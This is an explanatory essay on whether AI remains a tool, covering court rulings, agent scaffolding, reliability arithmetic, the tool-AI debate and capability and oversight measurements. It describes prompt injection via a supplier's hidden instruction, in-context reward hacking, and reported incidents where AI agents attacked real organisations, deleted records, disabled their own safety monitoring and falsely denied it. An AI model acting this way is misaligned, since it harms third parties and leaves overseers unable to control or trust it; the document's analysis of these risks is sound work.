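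American anti-discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, meaning those who act on its behalf. In July 2024, in Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be such an agent. If Mobley's allegations were true, employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She wrote that the software was "participating in the decision-making process", not just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". A spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants would not make its maker an agent, because the employer would still make the decisions. She also refused to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people, because that would let employers avoid the law by automating.

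In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its customers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Neither ruling established that the software discriminates, or even that it works as Mobley says. But under these rulings, evidence can settle whether the software is a tool or a decision-maker. The parties can find out whether recruiters read the applications that the software ranked low, and how often they overrode its rankings.

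In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered whether the airline was liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but linked to a page that said the opposite. The airline refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800, including interest and fees.

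Treating the chatbot as a tool helped the customer in this case, because it was the airline's tool. The mere-tool claim is usually about the person using the machine, but a chatbot on a company's website has two users, the customer and the company, and the company decides what it is for. The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, because he had no reason to think that one part of the airline's website was more accurate than another.

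An American judge expected more checking in a defamation case the following year. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and its answer falsely described the suit as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl had the real complaint to compare it with, had seen warnings that the program could be wrong, and soon found that the answer was false. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. The two decisions are compatible because Riehl could check the answer and knew that he should, whereas Moffatt was relying on the airline to know its own rules.

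Courts have said less about AI agents that act for their users. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser Comet includes an assistant that can shop for customers. Perplexity argued that the assistant acts for the customer and needs only the customer's permission. In March 2026 a federal judge in California provisionally sided with Amazon, finding strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court paused her order soon after. Even if Comet is only the customer's tool, Amazon may still be able to refuse it entry.

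Legislators have given judges little help with agentic AI. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find no widely adopted, binding legal definition of the term. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to the "provider" that develops a system and the "deployer" that uses it. Osmond and Jego argue that the Act leaves unclear who is responsible for the resulting system's actions when a firm takes another company's model, adds software that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database.

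### What the tests measure

Of the four conditions, aim most closely matches the distinctions in these rulings. The Roommates.com test distinguishes people who type their own words from people who must choose from a company's menu. In a footnote, Shwartz distinguished a video that a child searches for from one that TikTok selects for her. Lin asked whether employers had delegated part of the choice to Workday's software.

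The European standard is about the company's control and checking, not the user's. A host that knows nothing about what it stores may therefore be passive enough to escape liability, even though its users cannot check what they see either. The decisions about Air Canada and ChatGPT come closer to applying the condition of checking to the user, because they consider what a particular person could reasonably have verified.

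Control is an issue in the trials over autoplay, but there is little law on stopping AI agents. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty laws and other governance documents on AI and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. Perez also points out that control over an agent may be divided among many companies, so that stopping it in one place leaves it running in another.

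None of these courts made stability part of its test. The complaint about Experience Project used the phrase "feedback loop" for repeated invitations to the same people, but the judges did not think this mattered. A lawsuit usually concerns a particular injury, whereas a feedback loop may spread a small effect over millions of people and several years. For instance, it would be hard to claim damages for the change in whom people follow on X, even if everyone accepted the evidence.

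Judges also decide cases for reasons unrelated to how a system works. Kozinski wrote that courts should resolve close cases in favour of immunity, because otherwise websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" from lawsuits. That may be a sensible way to protect online speech, but it means some systems will count as neutral tools because the case against them was close. Most of the American rulings also came before any trial, when judges must assume the plaintiff's account of the system is true.

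Whether a company is liable or immune is therefore poor evidence of whether its product is a tool. A manufacturer may have to pay if the head flies off a badly made hammer, even though a hammer is a tool. Facebook kept its immunity even though the ruling compared its algorithms to the work of an editor.

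## What changes when a language model is given the means to act?

The law on AI agents is unsettled partly because different people supply an agent's parts. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as a "stateless inference engine". The model can book a flight or change a file only through the software around it, called scaffolding.

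### The parts of the scaffolding

The main addition is a loop that carries out each action the model requests and prompts it for the next. At every step, the model receives the whole record so far. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, usually stay fixed throughout. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the text in the record changes instead, as it fills with observations and error messages that affect the next reply.

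The loop would achieve little without access to other programs. A model cannot send an email, but it can write a line in an agreed format that names the email program, the recipient and the message. The scaffolding recognises the line and sends the email.

Because the model has no lasting memory, the scaffolding also keeps notes. Some, such as a to-do list, last for a single task. It saves others in a file that it loads at the start of later tasks, perhaps months afterwards.

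Permissions determine which actions the scaffolding will carry out and which need a person's approval. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes what an agent can do from what it has the authority to do. An agent that can delete a database may not have permission to do so for every goal. He argues that operating systems don't express this well because they check whether a user may delete a file, not whether deleting it serves the goal the user set.

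Finally, the scaffolding needs a stopping rule. The loop may end when the model reports that it has finished, or when it reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Foster points out that stopping an agent is harder than stopping an ordinary program, because an agent may sit idle for days waiting for something to happen, or start other agents that continue after it has ended. A spending limit that takes effect only once the agent has overspent is too late, so he wants systems that predict the cost of an action beforehand.

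The loop, the notes and the access to other programs all extend what a single command can set off, while permissions and stopping rules limit it. Most users write none of these themselves, so how well an agent meets the condition of control depends heavily on the company that built its scaffolding.

### From ReAct to the agents of 2026

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), from Princeton and Google, described an influential early version of the loop. The researchers gave PaLM, a Google language model, a few examples in which people had written out their thoughts and actions in turn. To answer a question using Wikipedia, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it or finish with an answer. Before each action it wrote a "thought", for example about what to search for next. The thought had no effect on the outside world, but it became part of the text the model read at the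 next step.

PaLM judged 60.9% of factual claims correctly with ReAct, compared with 56.3% when it reasoned without looking anything up. But on questions that required information from several pages, it did slightly worse with ReAct, at 27.4% against 29.4%. In a sample of failures on these questions, Yao and colleagues found that invented facts caused over half of the failures without Wikipedia and none of those with ReAct. Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, and in one frequent pattern the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. In one version, the researchers abandoned an attempt after five or seven steps and had the model use reasoning alone.

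*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later challenged the explanation for why the method worked. Its experiments suggested that alternating thoughts with actions contributed little, and that the model succeeded mainly when the examples in the prompt closely resembled the task. Small changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could disrupt its performance. If so, the written thoughts were a poor guide to why the model succeeded, which makes it harder to check an agent by reading them.

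AutoGPT, released in 2023, made more of the decisions for its user. In the Wikipedia experiments, the researchers had set specific questions and allowed only three kinds of action. A user of AutoGPT could enter a broad goal, such as researching a market. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes how the language model GPT-4 then repeatedly produced its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. The program attracted a great deal of attention, but it often repeated the same steps without making progress, which added to the user's bill.

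By 2026 agents had become ordinary working software, and Foster proposes a simple way to distinguish them from other programs: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Plenty of older software runs unattended. A program that keeps a group of servers in a chosen state may restart a failed one on its own, but it follows a rule that a developer wrote and engineers can test in advance. An agent works out its course of action after it receives the goal. Engineers can test how well it plans in general, but the agent makes each particular plan only when someone uses it.

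In *What working with agents is like (for educators who don’t know)*, Caulfield (2026) describes asking an agent how to adjust the centre of a chart, which he suspected was not the true average. The chart came from a collection of more than 30,000 events from US presidential administrations, with scores for significance and controversy. The agent inspected the chart's code, found that the centre was a fixed value, calculated the real averages and suggested three changes. One concerned a label he had not asked about, which described 64% of the events as "routine administrative & ceremonial" merely because both their scores were below four.

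Caulfield liked two of the suggestions and had doubts about the other. He then realised the discussion had missed the fact that some administrations had produced many more news events than others. The agent chose how to investigate, but it left him to decide what to change, and it improved his ability to check his own chart. He also knew the data well enough to notice what was missing. An agent can come quite close to meeting the conditions for a tool if it stops at the right point and its user is an expert.

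### One contract and many choices

Suppose a small print shop's contract with its paper supplier expires this month. The manager gives an agent access to her email and the firm's files, lets it sign routine contracts, and tells it to renew this one on the best terms it can get. The table shows what the agent might do.

| What the agent does | The choice the manager no longer makes |
|---|---|
| Reads the old contract and last year's invoices | Which records matter |
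| Estimates how much paper the shop will need | Whether next year will resemble last year |
| Asks the supplier and two rivals for prices | Whom to approach, and how much to tell them |
| Ranks the offers | Whether "best" means cheapest, quickest or most flexible |
| Bargains with the supplier | What to concede, and when to stop |
| Accepts a two-year term in return for a discount | Whether the saving is worth the commitment |
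| Signs the contract and tells the rivals | Whether to read it first |
| Saves a note that she prefers low prices | What the agent should assume about her next time |

A good human assistant might take every one of these steps, and the manager still chose the goal. But the aim condition for a tool also covers the steps, and she chose hardly any of them. She may not know that some of the choices arose. If she plans to move to smaller premises next year, the two-year commitment could be a serious mistake, even though the agent did what she asked.

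*Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes similar cases. An agent that books travel to a conference might choose a return flight on the morning of the last day because it is on sale. Another might fail to get an appointment with the right person and book one with somebody else who is free. Both agents have produced a result, so nothing alerts the user. Dignum and Dignum think this can be worse than doing nothing, because other agents may act on the result and the user may notice the mistake only many steps later. In the print shop, the supplier's software might already have scheduled the deliveries by then.

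The agent also reads text from people whose interests differ from the manager's. Foster observes that it processes an outside email in the same way as its user's instructions, so the system has no structural distinction between an observation and a command. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in its offer telling any AI system to rank that offer first. This attack is called prompt injection. If it works, someone who is neither the agent's user nor its maker sets part of the agent's aim.

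The manager could require the agent to ask before it signs anything. That would restore an important choice, though she would be approving one contract without having seen the offers the agent rejected. If she also asked to approve every email and ranking, she would have more control, but the agent would save her little work. Approval is worth requiring only before steps that are hard to undo.

### Why the number of steps matters

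Suppose the renewal takes 100 steps and the agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task, the agent's chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The table gives the chance of success for other numbers of steps and levels of reliability per step.

| Chance of success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
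| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

People often use this calculation to argue that agents will never be reliable at long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that it also has an encouraging side. If p is the chance of success at each step, the number of steps at which the whole task has a chance s of success is:

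H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The calculation also assumes that the agent never corrects itself. If it instead repairs 80% of its mistakes before they do harm, the chance of a lasting mistake at each step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. Self-correction can therefore matter as much as avoiding mistakes.

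Repairs do not always help, however. If the agent also wrongly changes one in every 200 correct steps, the chance of success drops back to about 50%. Some mistakes cannot be repaired at all. If ten of the 100 steps are emails and signatures that nobody can take back, an agent that repairs 80% of its other mistakes, and never spoils a correct step, has about a 76% chance of success. Wiener's worry about fast and irrevocable actions applies especially to these ten steps, where a human check is most valuable.

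The steps in a real task are not independent either. An agent that is bad at reading foreign invoices will make most of its mistakes on the few tasks that involve them, so more tasks will be free of mistakes than the table shows. One mistake can also make the next more likely, because the agent reads its own earlier work.

### When outputs come back as inputs

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning. They gave models a list of common words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total of the numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right. Even the best model in the main comparison, answering without reasoning first, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

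To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers. When they put in more wrong answers, the model was less accurate on the hundredth turn. Some of the decline came from the length of the record alone, and very large models largely avoided that part. But large models were still more likely to make mistakes when the record contained their earlier ones. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with another mistake.

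Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5, for example, could add more than 2,100 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. Many agents now reason this way, so they are probably less prone to this feedback than AutoGPT was. The task was artificially simple, and an agent negotiating with a supplier can go wrong in many more ways.

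Feedback can also pass through the outside world. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues described what they called in-context reward hacking, in which a model pursues an objective while it is in use and causes harm as a side effect. In one example, an agent trying to get more attention on Twitter retrieves its earlier posts and makes them more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. The loop resembles a recommender system's, but it needs no retraining and can run within a single task. Pan and colleagues concluded that tests on a fixed set of examples are not enough to detect this behavior, because such tests do not include the effects of the model's own outputs.

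An error message should stop a language model from repeating a failed call to another program, but it can make the model more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this in six small models, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters, compared with PaLM's 540 billion. When the models had four possible calls, the probability of choosing the one that failed rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the model had seen it fail.

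Most of this effect came from copying. Having the failed call in the text made the model more likely to write it again, almost regardless of the error message. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not solve the problem. Deleting the failed attempt was even worse, because it put the model back in the same situation where it had made the mistake. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

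These results may not apply to much larger models, but they suggest that an agent can't count on succeeding just by trying again. Gumaan cites Yang's analysis of software repairs, in which treating repeated attempts as independent overestimated the success rate within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

An agent may also drift from its goal over a long task. *Mimosa Framework* (2026) describes how a model can shift from completing the task to staying consistent with what it has already written as the record grows. In the print shop, an agent that called the old supplier reliable in its first summary might keep defending that judgement after evidence of late deliveries appears.

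Notes can carry such effects into later tasks. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tired of hearing that everything "looks fine" asked for blunt criticism, and the agent saved a note about the request. The researchers then had the agent assess a sound business argument. It claimed to find a flaw in none of ten cases without a note and in all ten with such notes. With a note, it called one step a straw man, though without a note it had praised that step for wisely rejecting a false choice. The user had wanted the agent to find hidden errors, not invent them.

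An agent like this fails the stability condition even though its weights never change. The user can restore some stability by opening the file and deleting the note, if she knows it exists. She has less control over how the scaffolding records a failed call. When an agent keeps repeating a harmful mistake because of how failed calls are recorded, the developers who designed the record are partly responsible, even if she chose the task and another company trained the model.

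### Does the agency belong to the model?

Some critics accept all this and still deny that such systems are really agents. *Critique of Agent Model* (Xing, Deng and Hou, 2026) distinguishes "agentic" systems from "agentive" ones. An agentic system gets its competence from workflows that engineers have built around a model, and the paper classes today's coding agents and "AI co-scientists" as agentic. An agentive system would have its own internal structures for setting goals, maintaining an identity, making decisions, regulating itself and learning. According to a passage that Downes (2026) quotes from the paper, it would, for instance, update its own parameters from experience.

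In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) go further and call the agency of language models a facade. They argue that only living organisms are fully autonomous at present, and that words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing to a mathematical description of what a model does.

These critics are right that a model without a loop stops, and that people supply the goal and the means to act. This gives the mere-tool claim some support, since there are always people behind an agent who can be held responsible. But it doesn't give the print shop's manager her choices back, and the supplier will hold her to the two-year term whether the decision came from the model's weights or from the software around them.

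"Workflow" is also misleading because it suggests that an engineer laid out the steps for renewing the paper contract. The engineers built a general loop, and the model worked out what to do inside it. Some of what used to be scaffolding is also now in the weights. Yao and colleagues had to show PaLM examples of how to alternate thoughts and actions, whereas developers now train models to reason and use other programs.

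Xing and colleagues want to build agentive systems, and argue that these could remain under human oversight. But by the four conditions, such a system would be even less like a tool. If it learned continuously from the results of its actions, it would depend on its earlier outputs much more deeply than an agent that keeps a file of notes does, and no one could undo the change by deleting a note.

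### The debate over tool AI

People argued about whether AI should act at all long before it could do much. In the 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute was trying to make a future superhuman AI safe by giving it the right goals. Karnofsky objected that it had neglected a safer option, which he called tool AI.

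Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares many routes, scores them and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He described this as a program that first calculates which action would best achieve some result, then summarises the calculation for a person. An agent takes the same first step but then carries out the action. As long as programmers can separate the steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. He expected this to be possible for advanced AI too, because nearly all the software he knew of could run as a tool.

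Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that the summary is harder than it sounds. A chess program can recommend a move, but the full reason for it may be a search through billions of positions. An advanced system might propose a molecule to cure cancer that no human expert could verify. If programmers then told the system to choose explanations that people find convincing, it might learn to convince them of falsehoods. He also denied that most software waits for approval. A car's stability control acts without the driver's approval, and a trading program places orders faster than anyone could read them.

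Yudkowsky argued that tool AI was not obviously the best approach and would need much of the same safety research, though he did not call it a bad idea. His strongest point was about whether users could check the tool's advice. Karnofsky's tool leaves the user in charge of every action, but a user who can't evaluate its advice is in much the same position as a junior doctor with MYCIN.

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tool AI would lose to agents even if it was safer. A person who has to approve every action is slow and expensive, so companies that removed this step would outcompete those that kept it. He also thought agents would become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run will learn more than one that waits for instructions.

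Karnofsky had considered a version of this objection, that people would build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of how to make AI safe, so security measures would be needed to stop them. But he was imagining people who would "unleash" a superhuman agent, and did not discuss ordinary companies selling agents that do somewhat tedious work customers are glad to hand over.

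In a 2019 report, Eric Drexler offered an alternative he called comprehensive AI services. He thought advanced AI might consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task such as translating or designing circuits. Some would help develop new services, so the collection could keep improving without any single agent pursuing goals of its own.

Each of these forecasts was partly right. The first widely used chatbots were close to Karnofsky's tools, because they gave people text to use or discard. He was also right that calculation and execution can be separated, since the same language model can suggest an email in a chat window or send it through scaffolding. But this also made agents easier to build, because once a model could describe a sensible next action, developers needed only a fairly simple loop to carry it out.

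Branwen's economic argument has held up best. Companies gave their chatbots the ability to act because customers wanted finished work, and by 2026 agents were a major part of what they sold. His argument about intelligence has some support, since models now learn by trial and error with other programs as well as from text. But competition has not removed people entirely. Caulfield's agent waited for his decision, and a customer may well pay more for an agent that asks before it signs a contract.

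Drexler's picture fits many of the other programs an agent uses, because they are bounded services, and some agents pass parts of a task to specialised ones. It fits the centre of the system less well, because a general model usually chooses which services to use and in what order, and it can combine them in ways nobody planned. Limiting each service separately does not limit what they can do together. For example, a service that reads files and one that sends email are each harmless enough, but together they can send a firm's accounts to a stranger.

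### Can AI remain a tool?

The best-known recent attempt to keep AI a tool is Scientist AI, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. They want to train a system to explain what it observes instead of to imitate or please people. One part would produce theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would include estimates of uncertainty in their output. The system would have no goals of its own, so it should have no reason to distort its answers to bring about a particular outcome.

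Karnofsky wanted programmers to leave out the instruction to act. Bengio and colleagues go further and also want to prevent a system from using its answers to act, in response to the danger Yudkowsky described of a program that chooses explanations for their effect on the reader. Their proposal is still a research programme, and nobody yet knows whether such a system could match the best agents or whether training could reliably keep goals out of it.

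The main objection is that other people can add the agency that Scientist AI's designers left out. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to increase a company's profits, take that action, report what happened and ask again. A short program could automate this loop, and the result would be an agent even if every answer were honest. Branwen's argument suggests that many companies would have a reason to build one, so restraint by the original designers would not be enough.

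Bengio and colleagues partly meet this objection by suggesting that Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the scaffolding would block the action if that probability was too high. In the print shop, the guardrail could stop the agent before it signed for two years and ask the manager whether she had agreed to such a long commitment. This would work only if the guardrail had enough information about her business to detect the risk, and if the company running the agent was willing to let it wait for her answer.

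## What signs show whether the comparison still fits current AI?

Agents range from assistants that stop after every step to systems that work alone for hours, so calling a product an agent does not show how far it has moved from being a tool. Measurements relevant to each of the four conditions now exist, but most come from AI companies or from evaluators who depend on those companies for access. Many of the measurements concern programming, where people first adopted agents on a large scale.

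### How much work do people hand over?

If AI met the condition of aim, people would give it short, closely specified tasks and choose all the larger steps themselves. They leave more of these choices to the system as tasks become longer and more open-ended.

The best-known measure of length is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs, not how long the model runs, which is usually much less. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives an agent six attempts at each. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. If the horizon is H, the chance of success on a task that takes a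 person t hours is roughly:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

The number b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half whatever b is. If H is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a ten-hour task, since 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. For a 99% chance, the task can be no longer than about 24 minutes of a person's work. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. But someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it needs the 99% horizon more than the usual 50% horizon.

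The usual figure has risen fast. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported in November that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply it by ten in a year.

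The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. Cotra, who now works at METR, notes that the 12-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained too few long tasks to distinguish the strongest models. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated results in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

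Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

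A more serious limitation is that the original tasks were self-contained and had answers that a program could check. An employee given a vague request has to work out what a good result would be, and models are weaker at this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In a June evaluation, METR (2026) had seen Claude Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended one.

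The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to ordinary delegation because it tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the scores it reported for its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A client still could not rely on an agent for most of these projects, but a year earlier an agent would have failed at nearly all of them. The projects in the index are already defined, so it doesn't test the part of a freelancer's work that involves deciding what the project is.

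AI models look less capable when tested on companies' own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on model training but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the running of trained models. The 46% success rate suggests a horizon of a few hours for OpenAI's research, compared with about a week on METR's tests.

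The gap looks even wider when the required success rate is higher. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company records with a benchmark-based estimate that the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. By Naam's ratios, the equivalent figure in the company records was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He derived the benchmark estimate from a general index of capability rather than METR's own tests, and some requests in the company records may have been impossible for anyone. These limitations would have to account for a more than hundredfold difference to explain the whole gap.

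Horizons also measure what a model can do rather than what people let it do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's programming agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. Only the longest runs changed much. The longest one in a thousand lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Most people still worked with the agent in short exchanges and could choose the next step themselves, while a few handed over whole jobs.

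### Do agents stay within their instructions?

A system that met the condition of control would do only what its user had started and allowed. An agent may exceed its instructions because it is mistaken about what it is dealing with or what it has permission to do, because it persists with its task despite good evidence that it should stop, or because it pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want. Clearer information can prevent many mistakes, but over-persistence calls for firmer limits, and an agent with a conflicting goal might try to get around those limits too.

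In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. It found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a closer analysis of the first three, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

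An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake. Anthropic thinks the model interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured carrying on, rather than simply making an error. When researchers reran parts of the episode, the model usually continued the attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real but treated it as a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional one. The model copied user data and deleted records. In reruns with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Its main error was therefore believing that it had permission, although attacking a real company without checking was also reckless.

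The clearest case of over-persistence involved Claude Mythos 5. The model published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then it got into a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. But its actions hardly changed when researchers strengthened the evidence that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

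Anthropic found no sign in these incidents that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task or had tried to hide what it did. However, it withdrew part of its July account, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it inferred too much about what the models believed from what they wrote.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, had taken a view similar to Anthropic's first one. He saw both the July incidents and an earlier break-in by an OpenAI test agent as containment failures that ordinary security practice could have prevented. He was right that proper isolation would have kept the models off the internet, as Anthropic accepts. But faulty isolation cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports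 that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and that the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Later in October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

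The false denial fits over-persistence least well, since denying an action does nothing to complete a task. It could point to a conflicting goal, but language models also give false accounts of their work when doing so serves no goal, so one denial is not enough to establish this. These incidents provide good evidence of errors and over-persistence, but at most a reason to suspect conflicting goals.

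The number of incidents is a poor measure of how often agents exceed their instructions, because a company that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. The three incidents in Anthropic's first report involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, but most runs probably gave the model no similar opportunity. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

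Using those rates to forecast ordinary use would be just as misleading. The models had instructions to attack something, and the exercises ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no other incident of similar severity. The incidents do establish that an agent with no purpose of its own can exceed its instructions by taking its assigned purpose too far. Wiener's bottle factory had the same defect, but it could act only within its own building.

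### How often do people review what agents do?

AI meets the condition of checking only if its users review its work in time to correct it. The most detailed data come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code. By default, the user has to approve each action, but a setting approves everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used this setting in about 20% of their sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%.

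Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible and may well be an improvement, since someone who approves every action can easily stop reading them. But people who let an agent do more also give it more chances to go wrong, so they may interrupt more often without watching more closely. They also interrupt for other reasons, such as to supply missing technical information or corrections (about a third of interruptions) or because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

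Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures support the comparison with a tool. However, people were involved in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex, where mistakes are presumably harder to notice. Irreversible actions can also add up, since at a rate of 0.8% an agent will take an average of eight in every 1,000 actions.

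Agents sometimes ask for human input without being told to. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which lets the user decide part of the aim. But the user depends on the agent to identify which choices are worth asking about, and Anthropic admits that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

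These figures are better evidence that a person was present than that the person reviewed anything. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading counts as involved, and automation bias makes such clicks likely. The figures may also miss some reviews, because Anthropic could not see whether its customers checked an agent's work later. Anthropic had Claude classify the actions, and the data end in early 2026. Since then, agents' work has become harder to follow in at least one place. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, so each agent gets only part of a person's attention.

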